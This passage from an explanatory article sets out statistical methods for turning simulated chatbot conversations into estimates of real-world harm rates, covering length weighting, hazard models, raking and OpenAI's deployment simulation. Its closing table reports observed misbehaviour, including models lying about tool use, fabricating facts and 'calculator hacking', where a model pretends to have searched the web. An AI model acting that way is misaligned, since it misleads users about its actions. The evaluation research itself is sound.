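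Post-stratification can handle this difference if the simulated users who leave early resemble the real people who do. The harm rate in the short group then reflects people with quick questions, and the rate in the long group reflects people in distress. The simulator therefore has to reproduce both what users say and when they leave. The hazard method doesn't need simulated users to decide realistically when to leave, but it needs them to keep talking plausibly after most real people would have stopped.

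*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* extended simulated conversations that had ended naturally before ten turns to the full ten. The average score for concerning behaviour rose by only 5.4%, and 83.5% of conversations stayed in the same cluster when grouped by how risk developed. Stopping early had therefore hidden little risk in this test. However, the comparison used the same simulated users before and after the extension, so it can't show whether real people who leave early resemble those who stay.

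A developer with real logs can check this assumption more directly by having a judge label the first reply in a random sample of conversations, then comparing the harm rate of first replies in conversations that ended after one turn with the rate in those that reached turn 10. If the rates are similar, the assumption is more believable, at least for first replies. If they differ a lot, the developer should estimate separate hazard curves for different types of user or use post-stratification.

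### Weighting turns instead of conversations

Post-stratification can also give the per-turn rate, using the same length weights. The evaluator adds up the harmful turns in all simulated conversations, counting each turn by its conversation's weight, and divides by the weighted total of all turns:

per-turn rate = Σ(weight × harmful turns) ÷ Σ(weight × turns).

Here, each sum runs over conversations. Dividing by the weighted number of conversations instead would give the average number of harmful turns per conversation.

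With full-length simulations, the calculation uses the share of replies that are harmful at each turn, not the hazard, because repeat harms count too. If *u*(*t*) is the harmful share at turn *t*, the rate is

Σ *P*(*L* ≥ *t*) × *u*(*t*) ÷ Σ *P*(*L* ≥ *t*).

The denominator is the average length of a real conversation. If the harmful shares in the four-turn example are 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.2%, the numerator is 0.20% + 0.18% + 0.24% + 0.30% = 0.92%, and dividing by 2.25 gives a per-turn rate of 0.41%. A simple average over the four turns would give 0.58%, because it gives turn 4 the same weight as turn 1.

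These figures agree with the per-conversation rate of 0.68%. There are 0.92 harmful turns per 100 conversations, and 0.68% of conversations contain harm, so harmful conversations average about 1.36 harmful turns.

### Dividing a simulation budget

Evaluators who can choose the length of each simulation in advance don't have to accept whatever mix their simulator produces. They could simulate each length in proportion to its real share, but this may leave too few long conversations to measure their harm rate well. Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies to the evaluation of machine learning models, gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of samples. It sets each group's sample size in proportion to

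*p* × √(*r* × (1 − *r*)).

The second part is the standard deviation of the outcome within the group. For rare harms, it is roughly proportional to the square root of the harm rate, so a group with four times the harm rate gets about twice as many simulations per real conversation.

The table compares four ways to divide 1,000 simulated conversations, using the invented harm rates from the Nubank example.

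| Allocation | 1–2 turns | 3–5 turns | 6–7 turns | 8 or more turns | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shares | 368 | 392 | 134 | 106 | 0.395 |
| Snowglobe's actual mix | 164 | 286 | 298 | 252 | 0.370 |
| Equal groups | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.366 |
| Neyman | 230 | 345 | 202 | 223 | 0.357 |

With Neyman allocation, about 820 conversations give the same precision as 1,000 sampled at real shares. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found gains of a similar size on a question-answering benchmark, with questions grouped by how uncertain a smaller model was about them. The mean squared error was about 91% of that of simple random sampling under both equal and proportional allocation, and about 84% under an approximate Neyman allocation.

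A count of conversations doesn't reflect the higher cost of running long ones. If the four groups average 1.5, 4, 6.5 and 9 turns, the Neyman split uses about 5,000 turns. The same number of turns would cover about 1,280 conversations at real shares, with a standard error of 0.349 points. Neyman allocation therefore gives a slightly larger standard error for the same number of turns.

When costs differ, the evaluator should divide each group's Neyman figure by the square root of the cost of one conversation. In this example, the best split becomes 37%, 34%, 15% and 14%, close to the real shares of 37%, 39%, 13% and 11%. If the hazard is small and constant and the cost is proportional to the number of turns, a conversation twice as long has about twice the harm rate and twice the cost. These effects cancel out, so the best split matches the real one. Running a larger share of long conversations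 than occurs in real use is worthwhile for the overall estimate mainly when the hazard rises with depth. An evaluator might still want more of them to measure the harm rate in long conversations separately.

A similar rule works for the hazard method: for rare harms, the number of runs that reach turn *t* should be roughly proportional to *P*(*L* ≥ *t*) × √*h*(*t*). In the four-turn example, a tester with 4,000 turns to use would start about 1,500 runs and continue 900 of them to turn 2, 850 to turn 3 and 750 to turn 4. The tester has to choose at random which runs to stop. This allocation lowers the variance by only about 8% compared with 1,000 full runs.

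These rules require harm rates that the evaluator doesn't know yet. A common solution is to run a small pilot in every group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies how to check AI outputs by hand, samples ten outputs per group and uses the results to divide the remaining budget. It adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot, so a group with no errors in its pilot doesn't get an estimated variance of zero and lose its share of the budget.

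A pilot of ten conversations is far too small when harm is rare. With no harm in ten conversations, the adjusted rate is 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%, and with one it is 13.6%. A single harm in one group would therefore increase that group's weight in dividing the remaining budget by about 65%, even if the harm occurred by chance. In the Nubank example, there is a 34% chance that no harm appears in any of the four pilots, in which case the rule falls back on the real shares.

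*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split. *TS-Neyman* instead updates the allocation as results come in, allowing for uncertainty about each group's variance. For a chatbot, the previous version's harm rates by length may be a better guide than a small pilot. A bad guess would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because each group is still weighted by its share of real conversations.

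### Lengths that were never simulated

A length weight is *p* ÷ *q*, so it is undefined for a length with no simulated conversations, where *q* = 0. That length also has no harm rate to multiply by the real share, and one can't be calculated from the weights.

This problem is easy to miss when the groups are wide. Snowglobe's simulations stopped at eight turns, while the 95th percentile in Nubank's production conversations was ten. In the example, eight-turn simulations therefore represent all longer conversations in the "8 or more" group. Neither the group's weight of 0.42 nor the effective sample size of 68% looks unusual, because both are calculated as if every conversation in the group had the same length.

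Suppose 5% of real conversations have ten or more turns and their harm rate is unknown. The other 95% contribute 1.31 percentage points to the overall harm rate. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 1.31%, if none of the long conversations contain harm, to 6.31%, if they all do. It is probably reasonable to assume that the long conversations are at least as risky as eight-turn ones, which raises the lower limit to 1.61%. Lowering the upper limit requires longer simulations or an assumption about what happens after turn 8.

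The hazard method makes the gap easier to see. If simulations end at turn 8, the formula counts harm only in the first eight turns of each conversation. The harm it misses can't exceed the share of real conversations that continue past turn 8. An evaluator can report that share alongside the estimate to show readers how much the estimate depends on untested lengths.

A length with very few simulations is nearly as bad. *Switchcraft* (2026), a system that chooses which language model should handle a request, sent 12.7% of single-turn requests and 19.2% of those with 5–8 turns to the wrong model. But only one of the 9,746 cases had 21 or more turns, and it was an error, so the error rate for that group is 100%.

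The table has no two-turn conversations, which suggests that it counts each message as a turn. If so, its longest group begins at eleven exchanges, and 3.7% of WildChat conversations are at least that long. Reweighting to WildChat's lengths would make the one case in that group count as about 360 cases and add 3.7 percentage points to the error rate. It would also reduce the effective sample size from 9,746 to less than 700. Limiting the weight would make the estimate less noisy but introduce some bias.

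Weighting by several characteristics at once creates more empty groups. Junker describes a survey of about 100 students in which five year groups and seven schools make 35 combinations, some of which will probably have no respondents. Four length groups, five topics and three levels of distress would make 60 combinations. Junker prefers to use fewer characteristics. The alternative is to calculate weights for each characteristic separately and multiply them, but this assumes the characteristics are unrelated. Length and distress are probably related, since distressed users may stay longer.

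### Use in published evaluations

No published chatbot evaluation appears to use either method to adjust a simulated harm rate to real conversation lengths. The pieces exist, but in separate studies. Bogdanov and colleagues and Li and colleagues estimated hazards over fixed numbers of steps or turns but didn't combine them with real conversation lengths. *Switchcraft* reports errors by length but doesn't reweight them.

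*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used similar weights to correct for question difficulty rather than conversation length. It rewrote test questions in different writing styles and excluded rewrites that changed the meaning. Harder questions failed this check more often, which left too many easy ones. The researchers measured each question's difficulty by how well a set of models answered it on average, then weighted the results to restore the original mix of difficulty.

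*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) comes closer, because it reweights simulated people, in this case consumers played by language models in market research panels. The method trains a classifier to tell simulated profiles from real customers' profiles. If the classifier gives a simulated profile a probability *e* of being simulated, the profile's weight is (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*, so profiles that look more like real customers count more. The paper also uses a low Kish's effective sample size as a warning that most of the information comes from a few profiles, as when a panel of 10,000 has an effective size of 100.

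With equal numbers of real and simulated conversations, a classifier given only their length would reproduce the length weights. At Nubank, 16.4% of simulated conversations and 36.8% of real ones have one or two turns, so a conversation of that length has a 31% chance of being simulated. Its weight is 69 ÷ 31, or about 2.2, as in the earlier table. A classifier has the advantage that it could also use topic, message length or tone.

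Other researchers have tried to produce conversations of realistic length from the start. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real WildChat conversations that averaged 4.31 turns. A simulator that followed a written scenario averaged 8.62 turns, but adding a length constraint to its prompt reduced this to 4.45. This is much closer to the real average, but it doesn't show whether the simulator produced the right mix of short and long conversations. Williams and colleagues avoid the need for length weights by starting from a uniform sample of real traffic.

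Nubank already has the data to test post-stratification directly. Alcobaça and colleagues know the length of every real and simulated conversation and whether it failed each of five checks. They could weight the simulated conversations to match the real lengths and see whether the simulated failure rates move closer to the production rates for all four chatbot versions.

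## When length weights give the wrong answer

Length weights correct the mix of conversation lengths but not the harm rate at each length. They therefore give the right answer only if simulated and real conversations of equal length carry the same risk:

P(harm | *n* turns, simulated) = P(harm | *n* turns, real), for every length *n*.

When this is false, neither the confidence interval nor the effective sample size gives any warning.

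Length weights can give the wrong answer when long simulated conversations have different topics or users from long real ones. Even when the topics and users match, the share of real conversations at each length may be out of date, because how long people stay depends on how the assistant treats them.

### Same length, different conversations

Suppose that 90% of an assistant's long conversations are about coding, with a harm rate of 0.2%, and 10% are companionship, with a harm rate of 10%. The overall harm rate for long conversations is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.18%. A developer worried about lonely users might simulate only companionship, and would find harm in 10% of the simulated long conversations. Length weights give long conversations their correct share of the total but leave their harm rate at 10%, more than eight times the true rate. A developer who simulated only coding would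 get 0.2%, about a sixth of the true rate.

Topic affects both how long a conversation lasts and how risky it is, so a comparison of short and long conversations is partly a comparison of coding and companionship. Statisticians call this confounding. Differences between users, such as how distressed they are, can also confound the comparison within a topic.

### Weighting by length and topic together

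A developer who knows the topics of real conversations can fix this with a joint weight, which works like a length weight but is calculated for each combination of length and topic. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 simulated conversations. The fifth column shows raking, a method for developers who know the real shares of lengths and of topics but not of their combinations.

| Type of conversation | Real share | Simulated share | Share after length weights | Share after raking | Harm rate |
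|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, coding | 71% | 30% | 54% | 75.4% | 0.1% |
| Short, companionship | 19% | 20% | 36% | 14.6% | 1% |
| Long, coding | 9% | 10% | 2% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Long, companionship | 1% | 40% | 8% | 5.4% | 10% |
| **Overall harm rate** | **0.38%** | **4.25%** | **1.22%** | **0.77%** | |

Length weights remove most of the error in the raw simulation, but the result is still more than three times the true rate. Joint weights reproduce the real shares exactly, so they give the true rate of 0.38%. To do this, they give each of the 400 long companionship conversations a weight of only 0.025. The effective sample size is about 515.

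Joint weights require a table of real conversations by both length and topic. A company might know only that 10% of its conversations are long and that 20% are companionship. In that case, the evaluator can use raking. The evaluator starts from the simulated counts and scales the short and long conversations to match the real lengths, then scales the coding and companionship conversations to match the real topics. The second step changes the mix of lengths, so the evaluator repeats both steps until the lengths and topics both match.

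In the example, raking gives 0.77%, about twice the true rate. The totals for length and topic are both correct, but raking preserves the simulation's association between the two (its odds ratio). Two thirds of the simulated companionship conversations are long, compared with one in twenty of the real ones. Raking works well when the simulation gets this association roughly right, but you can't tell from the totals alone whether it does.

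The main difficulty with joint weights is sparse cells. If 1,000 simulated conversations are spread over the earlier example's 60 combinations of length, topic and distress, each cell has about 17 on average. If the true harm rate in a cell is 1%, there is an 84% chance that 17 conversations will contain no harm. Merging cells gives each one more data, but merging long coding with long companionship would bring back the original error. A regression that estimates each cell's harm rate partly from similar cells is usually safer, though it adds assumptions about which cells are similar.

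Evaluators can also produce more data for the empty cells, which survey researchers often can't do. In the example, the developer could replace 300 of the long companionship conversations with short ones. This helps only if the simulated user can play the missing kinds of people convincingly.

### Simulated users are too agreeable

A simulated 20-turn companionship conversation can match a real one in length and topic but carry a different risk, because the simulated user behaves differently from the real one. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *DIAL*, using real conversations from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work.

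When general-purpose models such as GPT-4o played Ash's users, they were too compliant. They rarely became aggressive or disagreed with the chatbot, and they agreed with it and talked about changing their lives more often than real users do. The chatbot's replies also had significantly fewer problems, such as a lack of empathy, than in real conversations, and length weights can't correct these differences.

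Zhu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.3 70B on up to 160,000 real sessions, which brought the problem rate close to the real rate. They followed this with three rounds of adversarial training. In each round, a second model, called a discriminator, learned to tell simulated sessions from real ones, and the simulated user learned to write messages that the discriminator rated as more realistic.

The discriminator's verdicts became more accurate as conversations got longer. Before adversarial training, their correlation with the truth was 0.24 after the user's first message, 0.65 after the fifth and 0.80 after the tenth, where 1 would be perfect. After three rounds of training, the correlations were 0.06, 0.28 and 0.34. A longer conversation gives the discriminator more text to judge, so the rise doesn't prove that later messages are individually less realistic. But a short test of realism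 could easily miss differences that are obvious after ten turns.

The adversarial training also improved predictions about which chatbots have the most problems. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between simulated and real problem rates rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds, then fell to 0.78 after the third. These rates depend on GPT-5's judgment, and a human annotator who reviewed 100 real sessions agreed with only 45% of the problems GPT-5 flagged.

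Even a good correlation doesn't guarantee accurate rates. Zhu and colleagues retrained three chatbots to reduce problems, then repeated the experiment with simulated users that hadn't yet been adversarially trained. In simulation, the problem rate rose after retraining for all three chatbots. In production, it rose significantly for one, rose slightly for another, and fell slightly for the third, from 1.54% to 1.42%. Neither slight change was statistically significant. The third chatbot's simulated rate after retraining was 2.13%, which is 50% too high. Zhu and colleagues describe the trends as consistent for all three chatbots, but the third's rate rose in simulation and fell in production.

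Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found large differences between real and simulated users in ordinary tasks too. Their broader study, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulated users with real people in WildChat. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, gave each simulated user the real person's goal, and let it talk to a fixed assistant. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated conversations were spread across them.

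The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For coding, two sets of real users with similar goals scored 0.028, while the closest simulated user, played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. The gap was generally larger for writing, where real users scored 0.020 and the closest simulated user scored 0.411. The 0.411 came from a model trained on WildChat itself, so it may understate the gap. A simple classifier could tell real from simulated behaviour 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulated user.

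In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse users who gave orders and treated the exchange as a transaction. It produced too many friendly users who said hello, thanked the assistant warmly and said goodbye. Nubank's simulated customers were unrealistic in a different way, writing about three times as many words per turn as real ones.

An evaluator could in principle weight simulated conversations by these 500 groups as well as by length, but only if the simulation includes users from each group. If no simulated user is terse and demanding, there are no such conversations to weight. Using several models to play the user can help a little. When Mehri and colleagues randomly chose between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the divergence fell from 0.246 to 0.226.

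The study measured behaviour, not harm, so it can't show whether these differences make simulated harm rates too high or too low. The direction of the error probably depends on the type of harm. Compliant users made Ash look better than it was, but an enthusiastic user might be more likely to draw out flattery.

### When the assistant changes how long people stay

Even with perfectly realistic simulated users, the weights could be wrong, because they also depend on real conversation lengths, which come from an older model before the new one is released.

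Suppose 1% of 5-turn conversations and 8% of 20-turn conversations contain harm. With the current model, half of conversations last 5 turns and half last 20, so the any-turn rate is 4.5%. A new model has the same harm rates at both lengths but is more engaging, and 70% of its conversations last 20 turns. Weighting its simulations by the old lengths still gives 4.5%, but the true rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8%, or 5.9%.

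This error can make a worse outcome look like an improvement. If the new model's harm rates were also 10% lower at each length, at 0.9% and 7.2%, weighting by the old lengths would give an overall rate of 4.05%. The developer would announce a 10% reduction in harmful conversations when the true rate had risen 18%, to 5.31%.

Using the same lengths for both models is still the right way to find out which is safer in conversations of a given length. But it can't reliably predict how many harmful conversations will occur after release, because it ignores that the new model keeps people talking longer. Before release, a developer can at least report how sensitive the estimate is to the share of long conversations. In this example, every additional 10 percentage points of long conversations adds 0.7 points to the any-turn rate.

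There isn't much evidence on how strongly the assistant affects length. *Controllable User Simulation*, by researchers at Google and Tel Aviv University, includes new data from paid participants who shopped for shoes with differently styled assistants and could stop at any time. Across 13 versions of the assistant, average conversation length ranged from 3.12 turns, with one that took every request literally, to 3.62, with one that offered two options at a time. If the hazard were small and constant, that 16% difference in length would raise the any-turn rate by about the same percentage. The effect could be much larger for companion apps, where no purchase ends the conversation naturally.

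### Harm that ends or prolongs a conversation

A harmful reply can change how long someone stays. An insult may make them leave immediately, while flattery or encouragement of a delusion may keep them talking. Length is then partly a result of harm, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that later turns are riskier.

Suppose everyone plans to have five turns, but anyone who receives a harmful reply stays for 20. Each turn has a 1% chance of producing the first harmful reply, so the share of conversations that contain harm is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. In the logs, every 20-turn conversation contains harm and no 5-turn conversation does, even though the risk is the same at every turn. A tester who simulates fixed lengths of 5 and 20 turns would find harm rates of 4.9% and 18.2%. Weighting these rates by how common each length is in the logs gives 5.6%, which is higher than the true 4.9%.

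If harm makes people leave, the hazard method underestimates the any-turn rate. Suppose everyone plans to have 20 turns but leaves at the first harmful reply. With a hazard of 1% per turn, the true any-turn rate is 18.2%, but the hazard method gives 16.6%. It subtracts the harmed conversations twice, once in the share of conversations that reach each turn and again in the share still free of harm. The error is negligible when harm is rare. At a hazard of 0.1%, both figures are about 2.0%, but at 5% the method gives 45% instead of 64%.

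The exact formula replaces the two shares with a single one:

*R* = Σ P(*L* ≥ *t* and no harm before turn *t*) × *h*(*t*).

But finding that share requires harm labels on real conversations, and a developer who has those labels for the model in question can count the harmful conversations directly.

**Informative censoring.** The Kaplan–Meier estimate follows a conversation only until its first harm, so a person leaving after that doesn't affect the estimate, but a person leaving earlier can. If the people who leave before any harm would have faced a different risk from those who stay, statisticians call the censoring informative.

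In an example with 1,000 simulated conversations, half the users are vulnerable and face a 10% chance of harm on each turn, while the other half face no risk. If everyone stayed for two turns, 9.5% of the conversations would contain harm.

| Who leaves after turn 1 | Reach turn 2 without harm | First harm at turn 2 | Kaplan–Meier estimate for two turns | Share of conversations actually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
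| Nobody | 950 | 45 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 80% of users with no risk | 550 | 45 | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| 80% of vulnerable users not yet harmed | 590 | 9 | 6.4% | 5.9% |

The estimate is too high when the safe users leave, because the remaining group is unusually vulnerable, and too low when the vulnerable users leave. One correction is to give more weight to people who stayed when similar people left. In the second row, only one in five of the users with no risk stayed, so counting each of them five times brings the estimate back to 9.5%. An evaluator can do this only after working out which characteristics make people leave.

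**Competing risks.** The last column of the table measures something different from the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which is meant to show how many people would experience harm if nobody left. In real use, people do leave, and they can't receive a harmful reply in that conversation afterward. Statisticians call leaving a competing risk because it prevents the event under study, and they call the share of people who actually experience the event its cumulative incidence.

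The medical chatbots in *SIM-UT* could hand a case over to a clinician. If a chatbot hands over its most dangerous cases quickly, mostly mild cases remain, and a Kaplan–Meier estimate will understate the risk without handovers. But the chatbot will also hand over cases when real patients use it, so the cumulative incidence is the better prediction, provided that simulated patients leave for the same reasons and at the same times as real ones.

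### Labels that reveal the ending

Telling each simulated user in advance how long to stay, using lengths from real logs, gives it information about the end of the conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* explains why such information can distort everything that comes before the end.

The paper examines a common way of training simulated users. Researchers collect conversations with an existing assistant and have a language model read each one in full and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated". They then train another model to write the user's messages based on the label and the conversation so far. But the old assistant may have caused the frustration by giving poor answers. If so, the simulated user will get frustrated even when a new assistant answers perfectly. The paper calls this look-ahead bias.

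The paper's example is a shopping assistant that recommends one of two products. Customers buy the good product 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each product half the time, so half its conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the good product, so its true success rate is 80%. But if the evaluator labels conversations by whether the customer bought something and draws labels at their old frequencies, half the simulated customers arrive already committed to buying, and the simulated success rate stays at 50% whatever the new assistant recommends.

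For longer conversations, each turn contributes a factor to the error:

P(label | conversation before the reply) ÷ P(label | conversation after the reply).

The product of these factors over all turns, averaged over the labels the conversation could receive, measures how over- or underrepresented the conversation is in the simulation. In the shopping example, the chance of a purchase is 0.5 before the old assistant's recommendation and 0.8 after it recommends the good product. The factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, so successful conversations are 62.5% as common as they should be. If the replies have no effect on the label, every factor is 1 and there is no bias. Both probabilities come from the old assistant's conversations, so the error can appear even when the evaluator is testing that same assistant.

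Suppose the evaluator tried to repair the simulation by giving each conversation a weight for how much more or less likely its user messages should have been. When the new assistant differs from the old one, these weights can become extremely uneven. If each turn adds a variance of at least *η*, the variance of the weights after *T* turns is at least

(1 + *η*)ᵀ − 1.

In a small worked example, the paper finds a variance of 0.125 from one turn. If every turn contributed that much, the variance would compound to at least 0.80 after 5 turns, 9.5 after 20 and 360 after 50. By Kish's formula, 1,000 simulated conversations of those lengths would have effective sample sizes of at most about 555, 95 and 3. The variance would grow more slowly if later turns contributed less, as they might once a conversation had settled into a routine.

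The researchers also estimated this variance for shopping assistants left out of the training data. With the standard training method, it grew from 0.24 after two turns to 0.67 after three, 1.82 after four and 5.14 after five. A variance of 5.14 would reduce the effective sample size to only 16% of the actual number of conversations. These figures depend on classifiers that estimate the probabilities of each label, but the variance also grew rapidly in a repeat with a different family of language models, reaching 3.81 after five turns.

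### Conversation length as a label

The researchers don't analyse final length as a label of this kind, but their argument should apply to it. A conversation's length is known only at the end, and it depends partly on the assistant's replies. If a simulated user is told to stay for 20 turns because someone in the old logs did, the conversation will last 20 turns however good or bad the assistant is. In the earlier example, half the simulated conversations would still last 20 turns even though the true share is 70%.

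Fixing the length in advance would also hide why people leave. Suppose a real person left after turn 5 because the fifth reply was useless. A simulated user with the same limit would leave then even if the reply were excellent. Applying length weights after the simulation is less intrusive because it doesn't affect what anyone writes, but it still forces the final mix of lengths to match the old assistant's.

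The paper's results from WildChat also show that realistic length doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. The real conversations all have more than one turn.

| User | Average turns | Conversations with a highly detailed request | Conversations with gradual refinement of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Trained on real conversations, no label | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
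| Prompted with a persona and goal | 7.85 | 38.5% | 18.5% |
| Prompted with a scenario and a length limit | 4.45 | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| Trained to update its state at each turn | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

The simulated user left too early when it had no label, and stayed nearly twice as long as real people when its prompt included a persona and goal. Even with a length limit, it wrote highly detailed requests more than three times as often as real people and refined them less than half as often, although an evaluator who counted only turns would judge the simulation a success.

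Similar leaks could affect other simulations. Zhu and colleagues give their simulated user the person's background and earlier sessions, which is reasonable, but they also give it a summary of the session it is about to re-enact. If the original chatbot upset the person, the summary might make the simulated user upset with a different chatbot too.

### Ways to reduce the error

**Evaluators should use only traits that exist before the conversation.** They can safely define simulated users by their goals, experience or initial mood, because the assistant hasn't yet affected these. They can also weight by the topic of the first message or the person's past use, and let length vary in the simulation. This avoids forcing the lengths of conversations with an old model onto a new one.

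In *Controllable User Simulation*, simulated shoppers given the label "ends frustrated" became frustrated in 75% to 78% of conversations with each of four assistants, compared with 8% to 13% of real people. The researchers then replaced the label with an initial mood and a rule that repeated misunderstandings or long-winded replies would quickly wear out the shopper's patience. With this change, 39% became frustrated with a dry, technical assistant but only 10% with an empathetic one, so the test could distinguish between them.

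The drawback is that evaluators can no longer choose the outcome they want to study. If 1% of companionship conversations reach 100 turns, they need about 10,000 simulations to get 100 that long. Traits that are fully independent of the assistant are also hard to find. The researchers extracted their users' cognitive profiles from complete conversations, so even these profiles may reflect how the assistant behaved.

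In a later paper on describing people to a simulator, Mehri and colleagues separate a person's current task from habits that persist across conversations, such as how they give feedback. They still extract both from a finished conversation, then refine the description by comparing the simulated conversation with the original. Ten rounds of this raised a fidelity score from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10, but the refinement could also build more of the original assistant's influence into the description. Taking the habits from a person's earlier conversations would avoid that problem when simulating their next one, although it requires linking conversations by the same person.

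The evaluator can use real logs to estimate how likely people are to leave after each turn, given the conversation so far, and then apply those probabilities in the simulation. Suppose people have a 10% chance of leaving after a helpful reply and a 30% chance after an unhelpful one. If an assistant is unhelpful half the time, its conversations would average 5 turns. If a new model is unhelpful only 10% of the time, the average rises to about 8.3 turns. The evaluator can estimate this without any data on how long the new model's conversations last.

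*Controllable User Simulation* comes closest to testing this with a simulated user that updates its mood, mental effort and intentions at each turn. Its conversations averaged 4.78 turns, about 11% too long. In the shopping experiment, the variance of the weights after five turns was 0.14, compared with 5.14 for the standard method. The variance was 0.05 when the simulated user also had the new assistant's instructions, but learning to use such instructions requires training conversations with several different assistants.

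This approach needs detailed logs and a label for every turn. Those labels are far from perfect, since the simulated user's predicted states matched real shoppers' own reports of their emotions only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1. The approach can also confuse cause and effect, because people who ask difficult questions may receive more unhelpful replies and also leave sooner for other reasons. If the old assistant rarely gave harmful replies, its logs will contain little evidence of whether people leave or stay after one.

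A developer can release the new model to a small group, count the turns in their conversations and recalculate the estimate with the new lengths. This can be quick and doesn't require reading the conversations. In the example where the share of long conversations rises from 50% to 70%, a random sample of 1,000 new conversations would measure that share with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. That adds only about 0.1 points of error to the estimated harm rate of 5.9%.

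But people are exposed to the model before the correction is made, which defeats part of the purpose of testing it in simulation. Early users may also be unusually enthusiastic, and conversation lengths may change again as the novelty wears off. New length data would correct the 4.5% estimate in that example, but it would not help the developer whose long simulated conversations are all companionship when most long real ones are coding.

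## Regenerating replies inside real conversations

Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that length weights can't correct. A developer can avoid this problem by testing a new model inside real conversations. OpenAI does this with a method called deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues described in June 2026. OpenAI takes conversations between people and the current model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. If most long conversations are about coding, most of the long test cases are too.

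### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model, so that every eligible message has the same chance of selection.
2. Keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest.
3. Generate the next reply with the new model, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
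4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then have a judge model label each reply for every known kind. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real replies and compare the rates with the forecast.

Uniform sampling reproduces real turn depths without any weights. If *m* is the average conversation length, the share of sampled messages that come from turn *t* is

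*P*(*L* ≥ *t*) ÷ *m*,

which is also turn *t*'s share of all real turns. In the earlier four-turn example, about 44% of sampled messages would come from turn 1, 27% from turn 2, 18% from turn 3 and 11% from turn 4. A simple average over the regenerated replies gives the per-turn rate of 0.41%, which previously required weights.

Regenerating one reply per prefix gives a rate per turn, but it can't show how the new model's harmful replies cluster within conversations. Regenerating every reply in a conversation separately wouldn't solve this. If the new model gave a harmful reply at turn 3, the prefix for turn 4 would still contain the old model's reply, so the test would miss any effect of the first harmful reply on later ones.

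Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with file attachments. People may be more likely to choose a Temporary Chat for a sensitive subject, so the sample could underrepresent some of the conversations that matter most.

### How accurate the forecasts were

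The test used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, encouraging emotional dependence and inventing facts. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, but froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

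The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's challenging prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In the 13 where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' misses were ties, because no model gave an unsafe reply to the prompts about extremism. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

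Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to check how often the simulation was right when it predicted a large change. According to the published rates, it predicted 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the error from assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue.

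| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast error | Error assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
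| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

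Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change naturally works well when little changes, so this difference is partly a result of dividing the categories by how much they changed.

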